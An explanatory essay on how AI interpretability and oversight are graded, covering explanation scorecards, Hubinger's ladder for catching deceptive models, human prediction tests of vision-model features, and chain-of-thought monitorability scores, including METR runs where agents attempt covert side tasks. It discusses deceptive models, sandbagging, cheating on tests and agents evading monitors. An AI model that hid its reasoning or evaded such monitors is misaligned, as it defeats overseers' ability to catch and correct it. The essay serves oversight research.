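Other maturity models grade whole organizations. In *Beyond the black box*, Solaimani and Long (2025) propose one for financial firms that covers transparency, interpretability and accountability. They checked it by interviewing experts. Interviews can show that professionals find a framework sensible, but not that two graders would give the same bank the same level or that customers of a higher-graded bank understand its decisions better.

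### Grading the explanations themselves

The Explanation Scorecard grades only the explanations that a system gives its users. It grew out of discussions with developers in DARPA's program on explainable AI, and *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023) contains the current version. It has seven levels, above a null level for systems that explain nothing:

1. The user sees which features the AI looked at, for example on a heat map.
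2. The user sees cases that the AI got right.
3. The user sees cases that it got wrong.
4. The user learns how the AI decides, for example from a rule.
5. The user learns why it made its mistakes.
6. The user can explore what would change the outcome.
7. The user can give feedback that improves the AI or its explanations.

A system gets the highest level that any part of its explanation reaches. If the factory's classifier only produces heat maps, it is at level 1. If an inspector can also paint over part of a photograph and see whether the classification changes, the classifier is at level 6, even if nobody shows the inspector a crack that the classifier missed.

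The Scorecard's developers reported how often their raters agreed, unlike the experts who tested MM4XAI-AE. Three of the developers scored 34 systems from 33 papers. Two raters agreed on about 50% of the systems at first and on 70% after discussion. A third rater then joined, and the team dropped the assumption that each level includes all the lower ones. After these changes, pairs of raters agreed on 70% to 87%. After a last discussion, they agreed on everything.

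The final 100% agreement is weak evidence of how well the Scorecard would work for other people, because the raters revised the definitions to fit the same systems they were scoring. The initial 50% is probably a better estimate of how often two new raters would agree, although it comes from an older version of the definitions. Two people who assigned levels at random, in the same proportions as the final scores, would agree about 24% of the time.

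Some scores remained puzzling after the discussion. The team describes two image systems in nearly the same words. Both show heat maps and let users mark which retrieved images belong to a category, but the team put one at level 6 and the other at level 7. Another system explained an agent's moves in the video game Frogger with short written rationales. It received level 4, "Here's how it decides", although the team noted that the rationales did not describe how the agent works. As with IEEE 7001, a system can reach a level with an explanation that nobody has checked for faithfulness.

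The scale's developers call it ordinal and use it to grade how far an explanation supports users trying to make sense of a system. They say that they do not interpret it as a measure of the system's explainability. A study of apartment prices that used supposedly interpretable models got only level 1, because its participants saw lists of features and the models' outputs. In 2023, it was still an open question whether higher-level explanations give users a better understanding of the AI. Of the 165 papers in the team's initial search, only 11 discussed experiments with human participants.

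### A ladder for catching deceptive models

Hubinger (2022), in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, proposed eight levels centered on the problem of catching a model that hides its misbehavior. The earlier scales were not designed to show whether an overseer could do this. Hubinger's levels grade the tools people have for examining models, not individual models. Hubinger calls a model deceptive if it behaves well in training because it is actively trying to look good there.

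The ladder is based on a distinction between best-case and worst-case transparency. Best-case tools explain whichever parts of a model are easiest to understand. For example, a researcher might establish that one internal feature of the invoice agent responds to changed bank details. Worst-case tools have to determine whether something exists anywhere in the model. Finding a hundred harmless features would not rule out a plan to pay a fraudster when nobody is checking.

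| | Inspect the trained model | Understand how training produced it | Tools still work after developers train against them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| Worst case, model not deceptive | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
| Worst case, model deceptive | Included in level 7 | Level 7 | Level 8 |

The last column matters because developers will want to use a tool's findings to correct a model. If they train the agent until the tool no longer detects a plan to pay fraudsters, the plan may be gone, or the agent may have learned to represent it in a form the tool misses.

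Levels 4 and 5 are similarly limited because their tools are reliable only if the model isn't deceptive, and people with no better tools can't tell whether it is. Hubinger thinks the turning point is level 6, where developers might be able to block something deception requires before any deception develops.

Nobody has a procedure for assigning these levels. Hubinger concedes that it is very unclear when a level counts as solved, expects partial progress on several levels at once, and encourages other researchers to draw their own trees. The levels are ordered by predicted difficulty, and only some strictly depend on others. The level reached may also differ between architectures. Researchers could have level 6 tools for a small network that reads handwritten digits while still struggling with level 1 for a large language model. Even so, this scale is the most closely tied to oversight of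 the four, because its higher levels describe what an overseer could rule out. Experiments are needed to determine whether better tools help people find misbehavior.

### Who uses the levels

There is little evidence that designers regularly use written levels. Schor and colleagues interviewed 22 designers before IEEE 7001 was published, and 18 of them used no standards for the parts of a system that users see. *Evaluating Transparency in the Development of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Karanxha and Ofem, 2025) reviewed 28 studies from January 2019 to July 2025 that introduced or applied a method for evaluating transparency. Checklists were the most common method, with nine studies. In 23 of the 28, researchers had tried their method on a real system, dataset or use case. But most studies introduced a framework or tool, and the review found persistent gaps in benchmarking, so there is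 little basis for comparing grades from different frameworks.

Standards bodies haven't settled on one set of levels either. IEEE runs a separate certification for transparency, with up to three levels of criteria (IEEE, 2022). ISO/IEC 12792 is instead a taxonomy of the information that various groups may need about an AI system (ISO, 2025). People can use it to check whether two developers have disclosed the same things, without having to rank them.

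### Adding up the levels

If a buyer compares two products by adding up the levels in each profile, products with different strengths can get the same total. RoboTED's profile, (2,1,2,2,2), adds up to 9. So does (4,1,1,2,1), the profile of a hypothetical rival bear that can answer what-if questions but whose maker has less to show certifiers and lawyers.

The levels are ordinal, so the buyer could just as well add up their squares or their square roots.

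| Numbering | RoboTED | Rival bear |
|---|---|---|
| Levels as written | 9 | 9 |
| Squares | 17 | 23 |
| Square roots | 6.66 | 6.41 |

Squaring the level numbers before adding them gives the rival the higher total, while taking their square roots gives RoboTED the higher total, so the ranking depends on how the levels are numbered as well as on the bears. Adding the levels also treats equal levels for different groups as equally valuable. Level 2 means a data log for investigators but an ethical risk assessment for lawyers, and it is not obvious how to weigh one against the other. If one bear's level were at least as high as the other's for every group, its total would be at least as high under any numbering that keeps the levels in order, but the buyer could then see which bear was better without adding anything.

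MM4XAI-AE has the same problem, because its score depends on the chosen weights. The amphibian paper scored 28.37, and a paper on predicting pregnancy termination scored 68.36. Each met 15 of the 23 indicators, so with equal weights they would have tied.

Defenders of written levels can reply that the levels don't need to be added into a total. Winfield and colleagues also use them to set minimum requirements. In their second example, a fictional company called nextVac plans a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals and care homes. The company requires levels 1 and 2 for users and for the public, level 3 for certifiers and investigators, and level 4 for lawyers. It also records why it doesn't require more. For example, it says logging the reasons for decisions is not essential because the robot has few behaviors and does not learn.

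This reply is good, because checking a minimum uses only the order of the levels. An assessor compares a system's level for one group with the level required for that group, and squaring the numbers doesn't change the result. Both bears would fall short of nextVac's requirement for certifiers under any numbering that keeps the same order.

The users' scale needs more care because it is not cumulative. The rival bear is at level 4 and nextVac is at level 2, but the bear may have no manual. A requirement for users therefore has to name specific measures, as nextVac's does. A hospital that asked for level 4 logging, with reasons for each decision, would still have to work out how to check that the recorded reasons were the real ones.

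## The view that interpretability can be scored by what people can predict

Many interpretability researchers would test an explanation by what it lets people predict. Someone who understands part of a network should be able to predict how that part will respond to a new image. If they can't, the explanation has failed, however convincing it looks. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) argues for measuring this by experiment. Nobody can state necessary and sufficient conditions for many everyday concepts, so researchers have to measure people's judgments instead.

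*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, turns the idea into a formula for what it calls explanation utility:

P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

Suppose the factory's inspectors can predict 90% of the image classifier's verdicts unaided and 95% with a heat map, while an explanation raises loan officers' accuracy on the bank's model from 50% to 80%. The loan officers' explanation has the higher utility, 0.30 against 0.05, but the inspectors still predict their system better. The formula therefore grades explanations, not the systems themselves. To grade networks, researchers give people the same type of explanation for each network and test them on many of its small parts. So far they have done this mainly with vision models.

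### Matching units to labeled concepts

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), an early method, took its human judgments from images labeled for 1,197 concepts, such as lamps or the color red. People had supplied all the labels except those for the eleven colors, which the team generated for each pixel from an existing classification of color names. The team scored units, which in these networks are filters that scan the whole image. For each unit, they compared the regions where its activation was in its top 0.5% with the labeled regions. The score was the area of overlap divided by the total area that the two cover. If a unit's region has 100 pixels, the labeled lamp has 200 and they share 60, the score is 60/240 = 0.25.

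A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if it scored above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal size pass when they share only 8% of their area. A layer's grade was the number of different concepts its units detected. Bau and colleagues described the unit scores as "comparable across networks" and ranked four architectures by these counts, with ResNet first, then VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet.

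Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a unit gets no credit if it responds to something missing from the list of concepts. Wider layers also have more units that could match a concept. When the team tripled the number of units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and simplified the layers after it, the count rose although accuracy stayed about the same.

In their most important experiment, Bau and colleagues rotated one AlexNet layer, replacing its 256 units with 256 random mixtures of those units without losing information. The next layer can undo the mixing, so the network gives the same answers, but the number of detected concepts fell by 80%. They concluded that interpretability is separate from accuracy. The result also means that the grade depends on which units one examines, so two networks that give the same answer for every image can get very different grades.

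### Choosing between two images

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people could predict which images strongly activate a given unit in a vision model. For each unit, crowd workers saw nine images that activated it very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. They then had to pick which of two new images, one from each extreme, activated the unit strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The study covered 767 units in nine models and collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all quality checks.

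People chose correctly about 80% of the time. The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and their training sets from 1 million to 400 million images, but neither larger models nor larger training sets improved interpretability. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was then almost ten years old. Bau and colleagues had ranked ResNet above GoogLeNet. The two studies used different versions of ResNet and sampled different layers, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but they give little reason to think that the methods share a scale.

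The 80% also overstates what people understood. The test images were the most extreme in the dataset. When Zimmermann and colleagues drew them from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead, accuracy dropped sharply, almost to chance for people whose only explanation was synthetic images designed to activate the unit. Participants could recognize what activated a unit most but could predict little of its other behavior.

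Testing people is expensive, so in 2024 Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced them with a program that compares images. Write q⁺ and q⁻ for the strongly and weakly activating test images, E⁺ and E⁻ for the two sets of example images, and s(q, E) for the average similarity between an image and a set. The program's probability of choosing correctly can be written as

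p = σ(α · {[s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁺)] + [s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻)]})

σ converts any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5, and α controls how confident the program is. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 such choices. The scores reproduced the human results well, with a correlation of 0.98 across models and 0.80 across units. Noise in the human data limited the correlation across units to about 0.82 for any method.

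The program scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. GoogLeNet scored highest, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. Zimmermann and colleagues also scored a ResNet-50 at different points in its training. Its score was above chance before training, reached about 0.93 after the first of 100 passes through the data, and then declined as the network became more accurate. That peak is higher than the average score of any of the 835 finished models. The team suspects that the network first learns simple detectors, for colors and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones. If so, a high score may only mean that the network does not yet contain much to understand.

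### Right answers without understanding

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that people can pass the two-image test by elimination. If the weakly activating images show corn, the unit is not a corn detector, so a participant can reject a test image of corn and choose the other one without knowing what the unit responds to.

To find out how much this mattered, they repeated the test on two of the nine models, replacing the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's range, around rank 25,000 out of 50,000. Participants can learn almost nothing about the unit from these images, so they should have been right half the time. They were right in 60.0% of 2,480 trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% of 1,840 trials for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model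 processes words. Both figures are significantly above 50%, and they differ from each other.

In the original study, ResNet-50 scored higher than ViT-B/32, 83% to 80%. The order reverses when each model is measured from its own baseline, with ResNet-50 23 points up and ViT-B/32 about 26 points up, or 27 by Colin and colleagues' figures.

However, the reversal depends on correcting for guessing by subtracting the baseline. Another common correction divides the gain over the baseline by the largest gain possible. This gives (83 − 60.0)/(100 − 60.0) = 57.5% for ResNet-50 and (80 − 53.6)/(100 − 53.6) = 56.9% for ViT-B/32, which is practically a tie. The original gap was only three points, and Zimmermann and colleagues had found most differences between models non-significant. The control experiment is therefore strong evidence that raw scores on this test aren't comparable across architectures,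 but weak evidence that ViT-B/32 is more interpretable than ResNet-50.

The automated score probably has the same problem. The second bracket in its formula raises the score when the program matches the weakly activating test image to the weakly activating examples. If the strongly activating examples were useless, the first bracket would be about zero on average, but the second could still raise p above one half. The close fit with human scores doesn't rule this out, because those people could eliminate answers too.

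### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues designed two new tests that have no wrong image to eliminate. They also tested internal features found by sparse autoencoders, one trained for each model, instead of single neurons. To compare features with similar roles, they used the same 559 photographs for every model and picked the three features that mattered most to the model's classification of each photograph. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model.

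In both tests, participants first saw a synthetic image that activates the feature, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heat maps showing where it is active in those photographs. The first test measures localizability, which is whether people can predict where a feature is active. Participants saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to be active, and the researchers compared the click with the feature's heat map for that photograph.

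Let p be the percentile of the clicked spot, meaning the share of the heat map with values no higher than the value there. Let p_μ be the percentile of the map's mean value. The score s is

- 0.5 · p/p_μ, if p is below p_μ
- 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ), otherwise.

If a feature's mean activation is at percentile 0.7 and someone clicks a spot at percentile 0.85, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 · (0.15/0.30) = 0.75. For a feature active over a wider area, with its mean at percentile 0.5, a click at the same percentile would score 0.85. Colin and colleagues call the scale "chance-anchored" because a click on a spot of average activation always scores 0.5.

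The formula does not quite give 0.5 to people who click at random. A random click falls below the mean with probability p_μ. Clicks below the mean score 0.25 on average and those above it score 0.75, so the expected score is 0.75 − p_μ/2, which is 0.5 when p_μ is 0.5 but only 0.4 when p_μ is 0.7. This slightly lowers the scores of features that are active in small areas, which have a high p_μ. Models with such features scored best, so correcting this would probably widen the gaps between models.

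A more serious worry is that people don't click at random. On a photograph of a turtle, someone who ignored the explanation would probably click on the turtle, and that guess may succeed more often with some models than with others. The control with uninformative examples would show how much this matters, but Colin and colleagues ran it only on the older test.

The second test measures whether people can describe what a feature represents, a property called semanticity. Participants wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A separate model that matches images with text gave each description a plausibility score, based on how well it fits the parts of the photographs where the feature is most active. Descriptions of unrelated features score about 0.19. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

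### Six models on one scale

After quality checks, the analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Two of the six models, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned from labeled images. The other four are foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text. ViT-S is smaller than the other five models, which are similar in size.

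| Model | Localizability (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B scored higher than every foundation model on localizability, plausibility and agreement. The three measures also ranked the models similarly, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.84. This similarity is good evidence for a common scale, since clicking and writing are very different tasks.

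People rated themselves most confident that they understood DINOv2's features, but they understood them about the worst. DINOv2 was last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. A ranking based on how well people feel they understand a model, like the medical students' ratings in Herm and colleagues' study, could therefore have put DINOv2 first.

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance on three vision tasks, and concluded that the two are largely independent. Six models are too few to support this conclusion, because a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.81 to count as significant in the test they seem to have used. For image classification and for segmentation, where a model labels each pixel, all six correlations with interpretability were negative, from −0.48 to −0.77. The automated study also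 found a negative correlation across 835 models, so a moderate trade-off between interpretability and performance looks quite possible. The results do show that accuracy is a poor guide to interpretability, because DINOv2 and SigLIP classify images about as accurately as CLIP but score about eight points lower on localizability.

The scores rose with locality, which is how concentrated a feature's activity is in small regions of the image. Locality correlated at 0.91 with localizability and 0.99 with plausibility. A feature confined to a turtle's eye is presumably easier to point to and name than one spread over half the picture. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, also did much better than DINOv2. But Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar pattern across single units in 2023 and found no reliable relationship, so the pattern may hold only for learned features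 or for these tests.

### How far the scale extends

The ranking of the models depends partly on which kind of heat map researchers use. Colin and colleagues used a method called RISE in their main analysis. When they scored the same clicks again with another method, HSIC, every model's localizability fell by 6 to 14 points. ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over the best foundation model shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4. ViT-S dropped from second place to fourth, behind DINOv3 and CLIP. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.71, which is not statistically significant with six models.

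Plausibility also depends on the scoring model. The main scorer was a version of CLIP, one of the models under test, and with it CLIP came first among the four foundation models. With a different scorer, BLIP, CLIP came fifth of the six models. ViT-B stayed ahead of the four foundation models and SigLIP stayed last with all seven scorers tested, so the top and bottom of the table are more reliable than the middle.

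The sparse autoencoders also fail to capture part of each network's activations. The autoencoder for ViT-B accounted for 72% of the variation in the activations, compared with 90% for SigLIP. Colin and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain the results, because ViT-S and ViT-B have almost equal percentages but differ by nearly six points on localizability. Still, the three networks that the autoencoders captured least well, ViT-S, ViT-B and CLIP, have the three highest localizability scores. One possible reason is that the missing parts are harder to interpret, so leaving them out would inflate those networks' scores.

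The team trained a second autoencoder for each model from a different random start, and it recovered between 50% and 84% of the original features, depending on the model. However, restricting the analysis to the recovered features changed no model's localizability by more than 3.3 points, and both supervised models still ranked highest.

All the features came from a single late layer of each network. In the automated study of 835 models, scores dropped in the early layers, rose through most of the network and fell again near the end, so one layer may not represent the rest. The photographs all came from ImageNet, which sorts images into categories such as "mud turtle", and this may favor networks trained to name such categories. The models might rank differently on medical scans.

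The scale covers only six vision transformers and one audience. The participants were native English speakers recruited online, who spent 10 to 13 minutes on the task. The factory's engineers, who look at cracked metal all day, might find quite different features easy to recognize. The bank's tree has no heat maps to click on. People could write descriptions of the invoice agent's features, but nobody has shown that a 0.27 for text would mean the same as a 0.27 for images. Colin and colleagues also caution that a model with more interpretable features may still behave unpredictably in use.

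### Neurons or learned features

The team's move to sparse autoencoders follows a view that was standard for several years. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for people to understand, because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. The usual example is a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

Learned features also avoid the problem that Bau's rotation exposed. If someone rotates a layer's activations, they can rotate the autoencoder's weights to match and get exactly the same features and error. Any score based on those features stays the same, whereas a score based on neurons can drop sharply.

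It is less clear that learned features are easier for people to predict. In a pilot, Colin and colleagues tested 80 DINOv2 neurons and got an average of 0.56, compared with 0.71 for the model's learned features in the main study, but this was not a controlled comparison. In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues found no systematic difference between original units and autoencoder features on the automated two-image score.

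In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged the standard view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

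Part of this jump comes from better tools and newer models, and part from a different idea of what counts as one job. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron has one job rather than two, because it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata says that the percentage depends on where one sets such thresholds, and warns against relying on any single score for how clean a network is.

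A prediction test can't easily settle which view is right. Someone who sees example images of cats and cars will correctly pick a new image of a cat without having noticed the V. This may help explain why GoogLeNet ranked first of 835 models in the automated study, although Cammarata and colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. The automated study also skipped each model's last layer, which may be part of the reason.

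Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron contributes to a language model's output as well as at what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 promotes the word "John" both when the text is about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs mix hacking with the Bible, and an automated description of when it activates doesn't mention "John", but it has the same effect on the output in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. That figure doesn't count neurons that contribute one concept in one case and an unrelated concept in another.

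The tests on vision models described above all measure how well people can tell what activates a unit, so they would miss what Shone and Dunlap found. An overseer may care more about how a unit affects the output. To stop the invoice agent from paying a fraudster, it is probably more useful to know which neurons push it toward paying than which ones respond to the word "invoice".

Goodfire has also tested whether descriptions of neurons support predictions, using an AI judge in place of people. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that a judge given these descriptions could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text 95% of the time. Random text is an easy contrast, much like the extreme images in the two-image test, and accuracy might fall with passages that nearly activate the neuron. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons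 have several unrelated meanings.

Some researchers doubt that the argument over neurons changes much. *Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because people can know the main function of most neurons without knowing how they work together.

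Scores that average over units, including those of Zimmermann's and Colin's teams, don't account for how many neurons a model needs to make a prediction. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token, which is a word or piece of a word, to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it needs about twenty times as many. If people could predict every neuron in both models equally well, the two would get the same score, even though someone tracing a single prediction through the larger one would have about twenty times as many neurons to follow.

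## The view that a system should be graded by how well a monitor catches misbehavior

Some researchers would score a system by how well a monitor detects misbehavior, rather than by the quality of its explanations. If a monitor can tell when the model is misbehaving, an overseer may not need to trace a prediction through thousands of neurons. For example, if a monitor reading the invoice agent's chain of thought flags a payment to a fraudster before it is made, it matters little whether anyone could have explained what the agent's neurons were doing.

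In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations supported chain-of-thought monitoring as promising but imperfect and possibly fragile. OpenAI then tried to measure monitorability in the paper "Monitoring Monitorability", which contains 13 evaluations in 24 test environments and was introduced in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to "predict properties of interest about an agent's behavior". Most of these properties are kinds of misbehavior, such as deception, but some are harmless, such as whether the model relied on a hint.

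Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, explain why they score monitorability rather than faithfulness. A model doing long multiplication may leave out the step 2 × 2 = 4. Its chain of thought is then not completely faithful, but a monitor that can supply the missing step can still follow it. They consider complete faithfulness too strict a requirement, and hard or impossible to measure. Monitoring can fail because the chain of thought omits something relevant or because the monitor can't interpret what is there. Both problems lower a detection score, so the score alone can't distinguish between them.

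### Three kinds of test

In an intervention test, researchers change something in the task and check whether the monitor can identify why the model's behavior changed. For example, a model might pick answer B to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time, but 60% of the time when the prompt contains a hint pointing to B. The hint accounts for at least (0.6 − 0.3)/0.6 = half of the B answers, but nobody can tell which of the individual answers it caused. The monitor therefore gets full marks for detection if it reports the hint in at least half of the runs that end in B.

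Process tests use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a math problem that requires certain theorems. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to detect which steps the model took.

In an outcome-property test, researchers can check the property from the output. For example, they may give a model a programming task with a limit so tight that no legitimate program should pass. If the model's program passes, the model presumably cheated, and the monitor should have flagged it.

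### Multiplying two rates

OpenAI's score is called g-mean²:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of good cases that it leaves alone. A monitor with both rates at 90% scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and so does one that flags nothing.

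Scores between these extremes can be misleading. Flagging cases by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A monitor that catches 20% of misbehavior and never raises a false alarm scores 0.20, although most companies would prefer it to the coin toss.

The score deliberately ignores how often the model misbehaves. *CoT monitorability*, a blog post defending this choice, compares it with F1, a common score that combines the true positive rate with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. If π is the share of cases that are bad,

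F1 = 2π·TPR / [π(1 + TPR) + (1 − π)(1 − TNR)]

where TPR and TNR are the two rates. Suppose a monitor has rates of 0.99 and 0.99 on two models, one of which misbehaves 90% of the time and the other 1% of the time. F1 is 0.99 for the first model and 0.66 for the second. (The post puts the second figure at 0.33, but its own formula gives 0.66.) F1 would make the better-behaved model look much harder to monitor, even though the monitor works equally well on both. The g-mean² is 0.98 for each.

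This is a good reason to leave π out of a grade for monitorability, but anyone who runs a monitor has to account for it. Suppose the invoice agent takes a million actions and one in 1,000 is bad. A monitor with rates of 0.9 and 0.9, and so a score of 0.81, catches 900 of the 1,000 bad actions. It also flags 10% of the 999,000 good ones, which is 99,900 false alarms, so only about 0.9% of its 100,800 alarms are correct. If half of the agent's actions were bad, the same monitor would have the same score, but 90% of its alarms would be correct.

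Very different monitors can also get the same score. The blog post points out that rates of 0.64 and 1 give the same result as 0.8 and 0.8. Here are both, and the reverse of the first, for the same million actions:

| True positive rate | True negative rate | g-mean² | Bad actions missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 360 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 200 | 199,800 |
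| 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 | 359,640 |

A company would need more than the score to choose a monitor. If it had two people to review alarms, it could use only the first monitor. If it could not survive a single large theft, it might want the third, even though it would have to check more than a third of its payments.

Averages across tests depend on how the scores are numbered, as they did with RoboTED's levels. The blog post discusses the g-mean, which is the square root of OpenAI's score. The two measures put models in the same order on any one test, but averaging can change the order. Suppose model A has g-means of 0.9 and 0.5 on two tests and model B has 0.72 on both. B has the higher average g-mean, 0.72 to 0.70, but A has the higher average on OpenAI's score, 0.53 to 0.52.

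### Longer reasoning and smaller models

In December 2025, OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models could be monitored fairly easily, though not perfectly. Besides its own models, the comparison included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model, whose full chains of thought were available to outsiders. Results also varied by subject, and scores were very low on Scruples, a test in which the monitor looks for signs that a model is telling users what they want to hear.

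In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final answers. Models were also easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. One model can therefore have several grades, depending on how long its user lets it reason.

Larger models can do more of their reasoning in their activations, which a monitor that reads only text can't access. To test whether this matters, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, varied a hundredfold in computation. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. However, it used more computation for each answer and sometimes performed slightly worse, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The size of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained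 each model only once, and a medium-sized one was well off the trend.

Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers, might also have taught models to write less revealing reasoning. Two large training runs showed no material decline, but OpenAI warned that this might not hold for much larger runs.

Even for the same model, task and answer, the score can change if the model is asked follow-up questions. When OpenAI asked models questions such as whether they had used a hint, and let the monitor read the reasoning behind the replies, scores rose. They rose less when the monitor saw only the replies.

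### The monitor is half of the score

OpenAI calls monitorability a two-sided property because it depends on both the monitor and the model. When OpenAI tested various monitors on GPT-5 Thinking, larger and more capable monitors generally did better, and monitors that were reasoning models did better with more time to reason.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published early results on many pairs of agents and monitors in January 2026. Each agent had one of six main tasks and one of nine short side tasks, and the monitor was told only about the main task. METR set the alarm threshold for each pair so that the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of the runs that had no side task. More capable monitors caught more side tasks, and more capable agents were caught less often.

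When the monitors could read GPT-5's reasoning, they caught an average of 80% of the runs in which it completed the side task, compared with 52% when the reasoning was hidden. (METR's summary gives the rise as over 50 percentage points, which seems to be the relative increase, 28/52 = 54%.) With a true negative rate of 0.95, these figures correspond to g-mean² scores of about 0.76 and 0.49 for the same agent and the same group of monitors.

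Reading the reasoning helped monitors less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This may be because METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, or because monitors already caught it very often without them. A comparison between the two agents would therefore partly reflect how much reasoning their developers were willing to share. METR also warned that it had few tasks and had not trained or prompted the agents and monitors for the best performance.

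A better monitor could change the ranking, because there is no reason to expect it to raise every model's score by the same amount. For example, suppose two agents process invoices. Agent A writes in plain English but sometimes leaves out why it made a payment. Agent B records everything, but in dense shorthand that a small monitor can barely follow.

| | Small monitor | Large monitor |
|---|---|---|
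| Agent A, plain but incomplete | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 | 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 |
| Agent B, complete but dense | 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45 | 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 |

The large monitor can't recover what Agent A never wrote, but it can read Agent B's shorthand, so the ranking of the two agents reverses. A ranking of models therefore needs a fixed monitor that sees the same kinds of evidence for each model. But companies will replace their monitors as better ones appear, and a ranking made with an old monitor may not apply to the new one.

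The score could also apply to other architectures, since the formula only needs cases that somebody has labeled good or bad. A monitor could read the twelve answers behind each of the bank's refusals and check whether the decision tree had used a forbidden fact, such as the applicant's religion. It would probably score close to 1. But that wouldn't show that the tree is easier to oversee than an invoice agent with a score of 0.81, because the two scores would measure different tasks, and looking for one forbidden question is far easier than recognizing fraud. The monitor could also be a person, and auditing games measure something related.

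### Trouble with the tests

OpenAI released most of its test data and code in April 2026 so that other developers could report the same score. In August, outside researchers who had worked with the release argued that measuring monitorability is still unsolved. They considered the tests valuable but found faults in each type.

In intervention tests, hints often have no effect on the model, which leaves the monitor with nothing to detect. Guan and colleagues had already run into this problem. Their original rule kept every question on which the hint seemed to have any effect, but about half of all hints with no effect will seem to have one by chance.

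The rule had produced a false alarm about sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. During one training run, the model mostly stopped sandbagging, but the rule still penalized the monitor for not detecting it, so monitorability on the sandbagging test appeared to fall.

A model answers each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it. Under the new rule, Guan and colleagues use 18 runs of each kind to decide whether the hint works and the other 12 of each to score the monitor, so a lucky result in the first group can't inflate the monitor's score. A question qualifies only if the hint's effect is more than 1.96 times its standard error, and they report no score if fewer than 10% of questions qualify. As a result, the later part of the training run no longer gets a sandbagging score.

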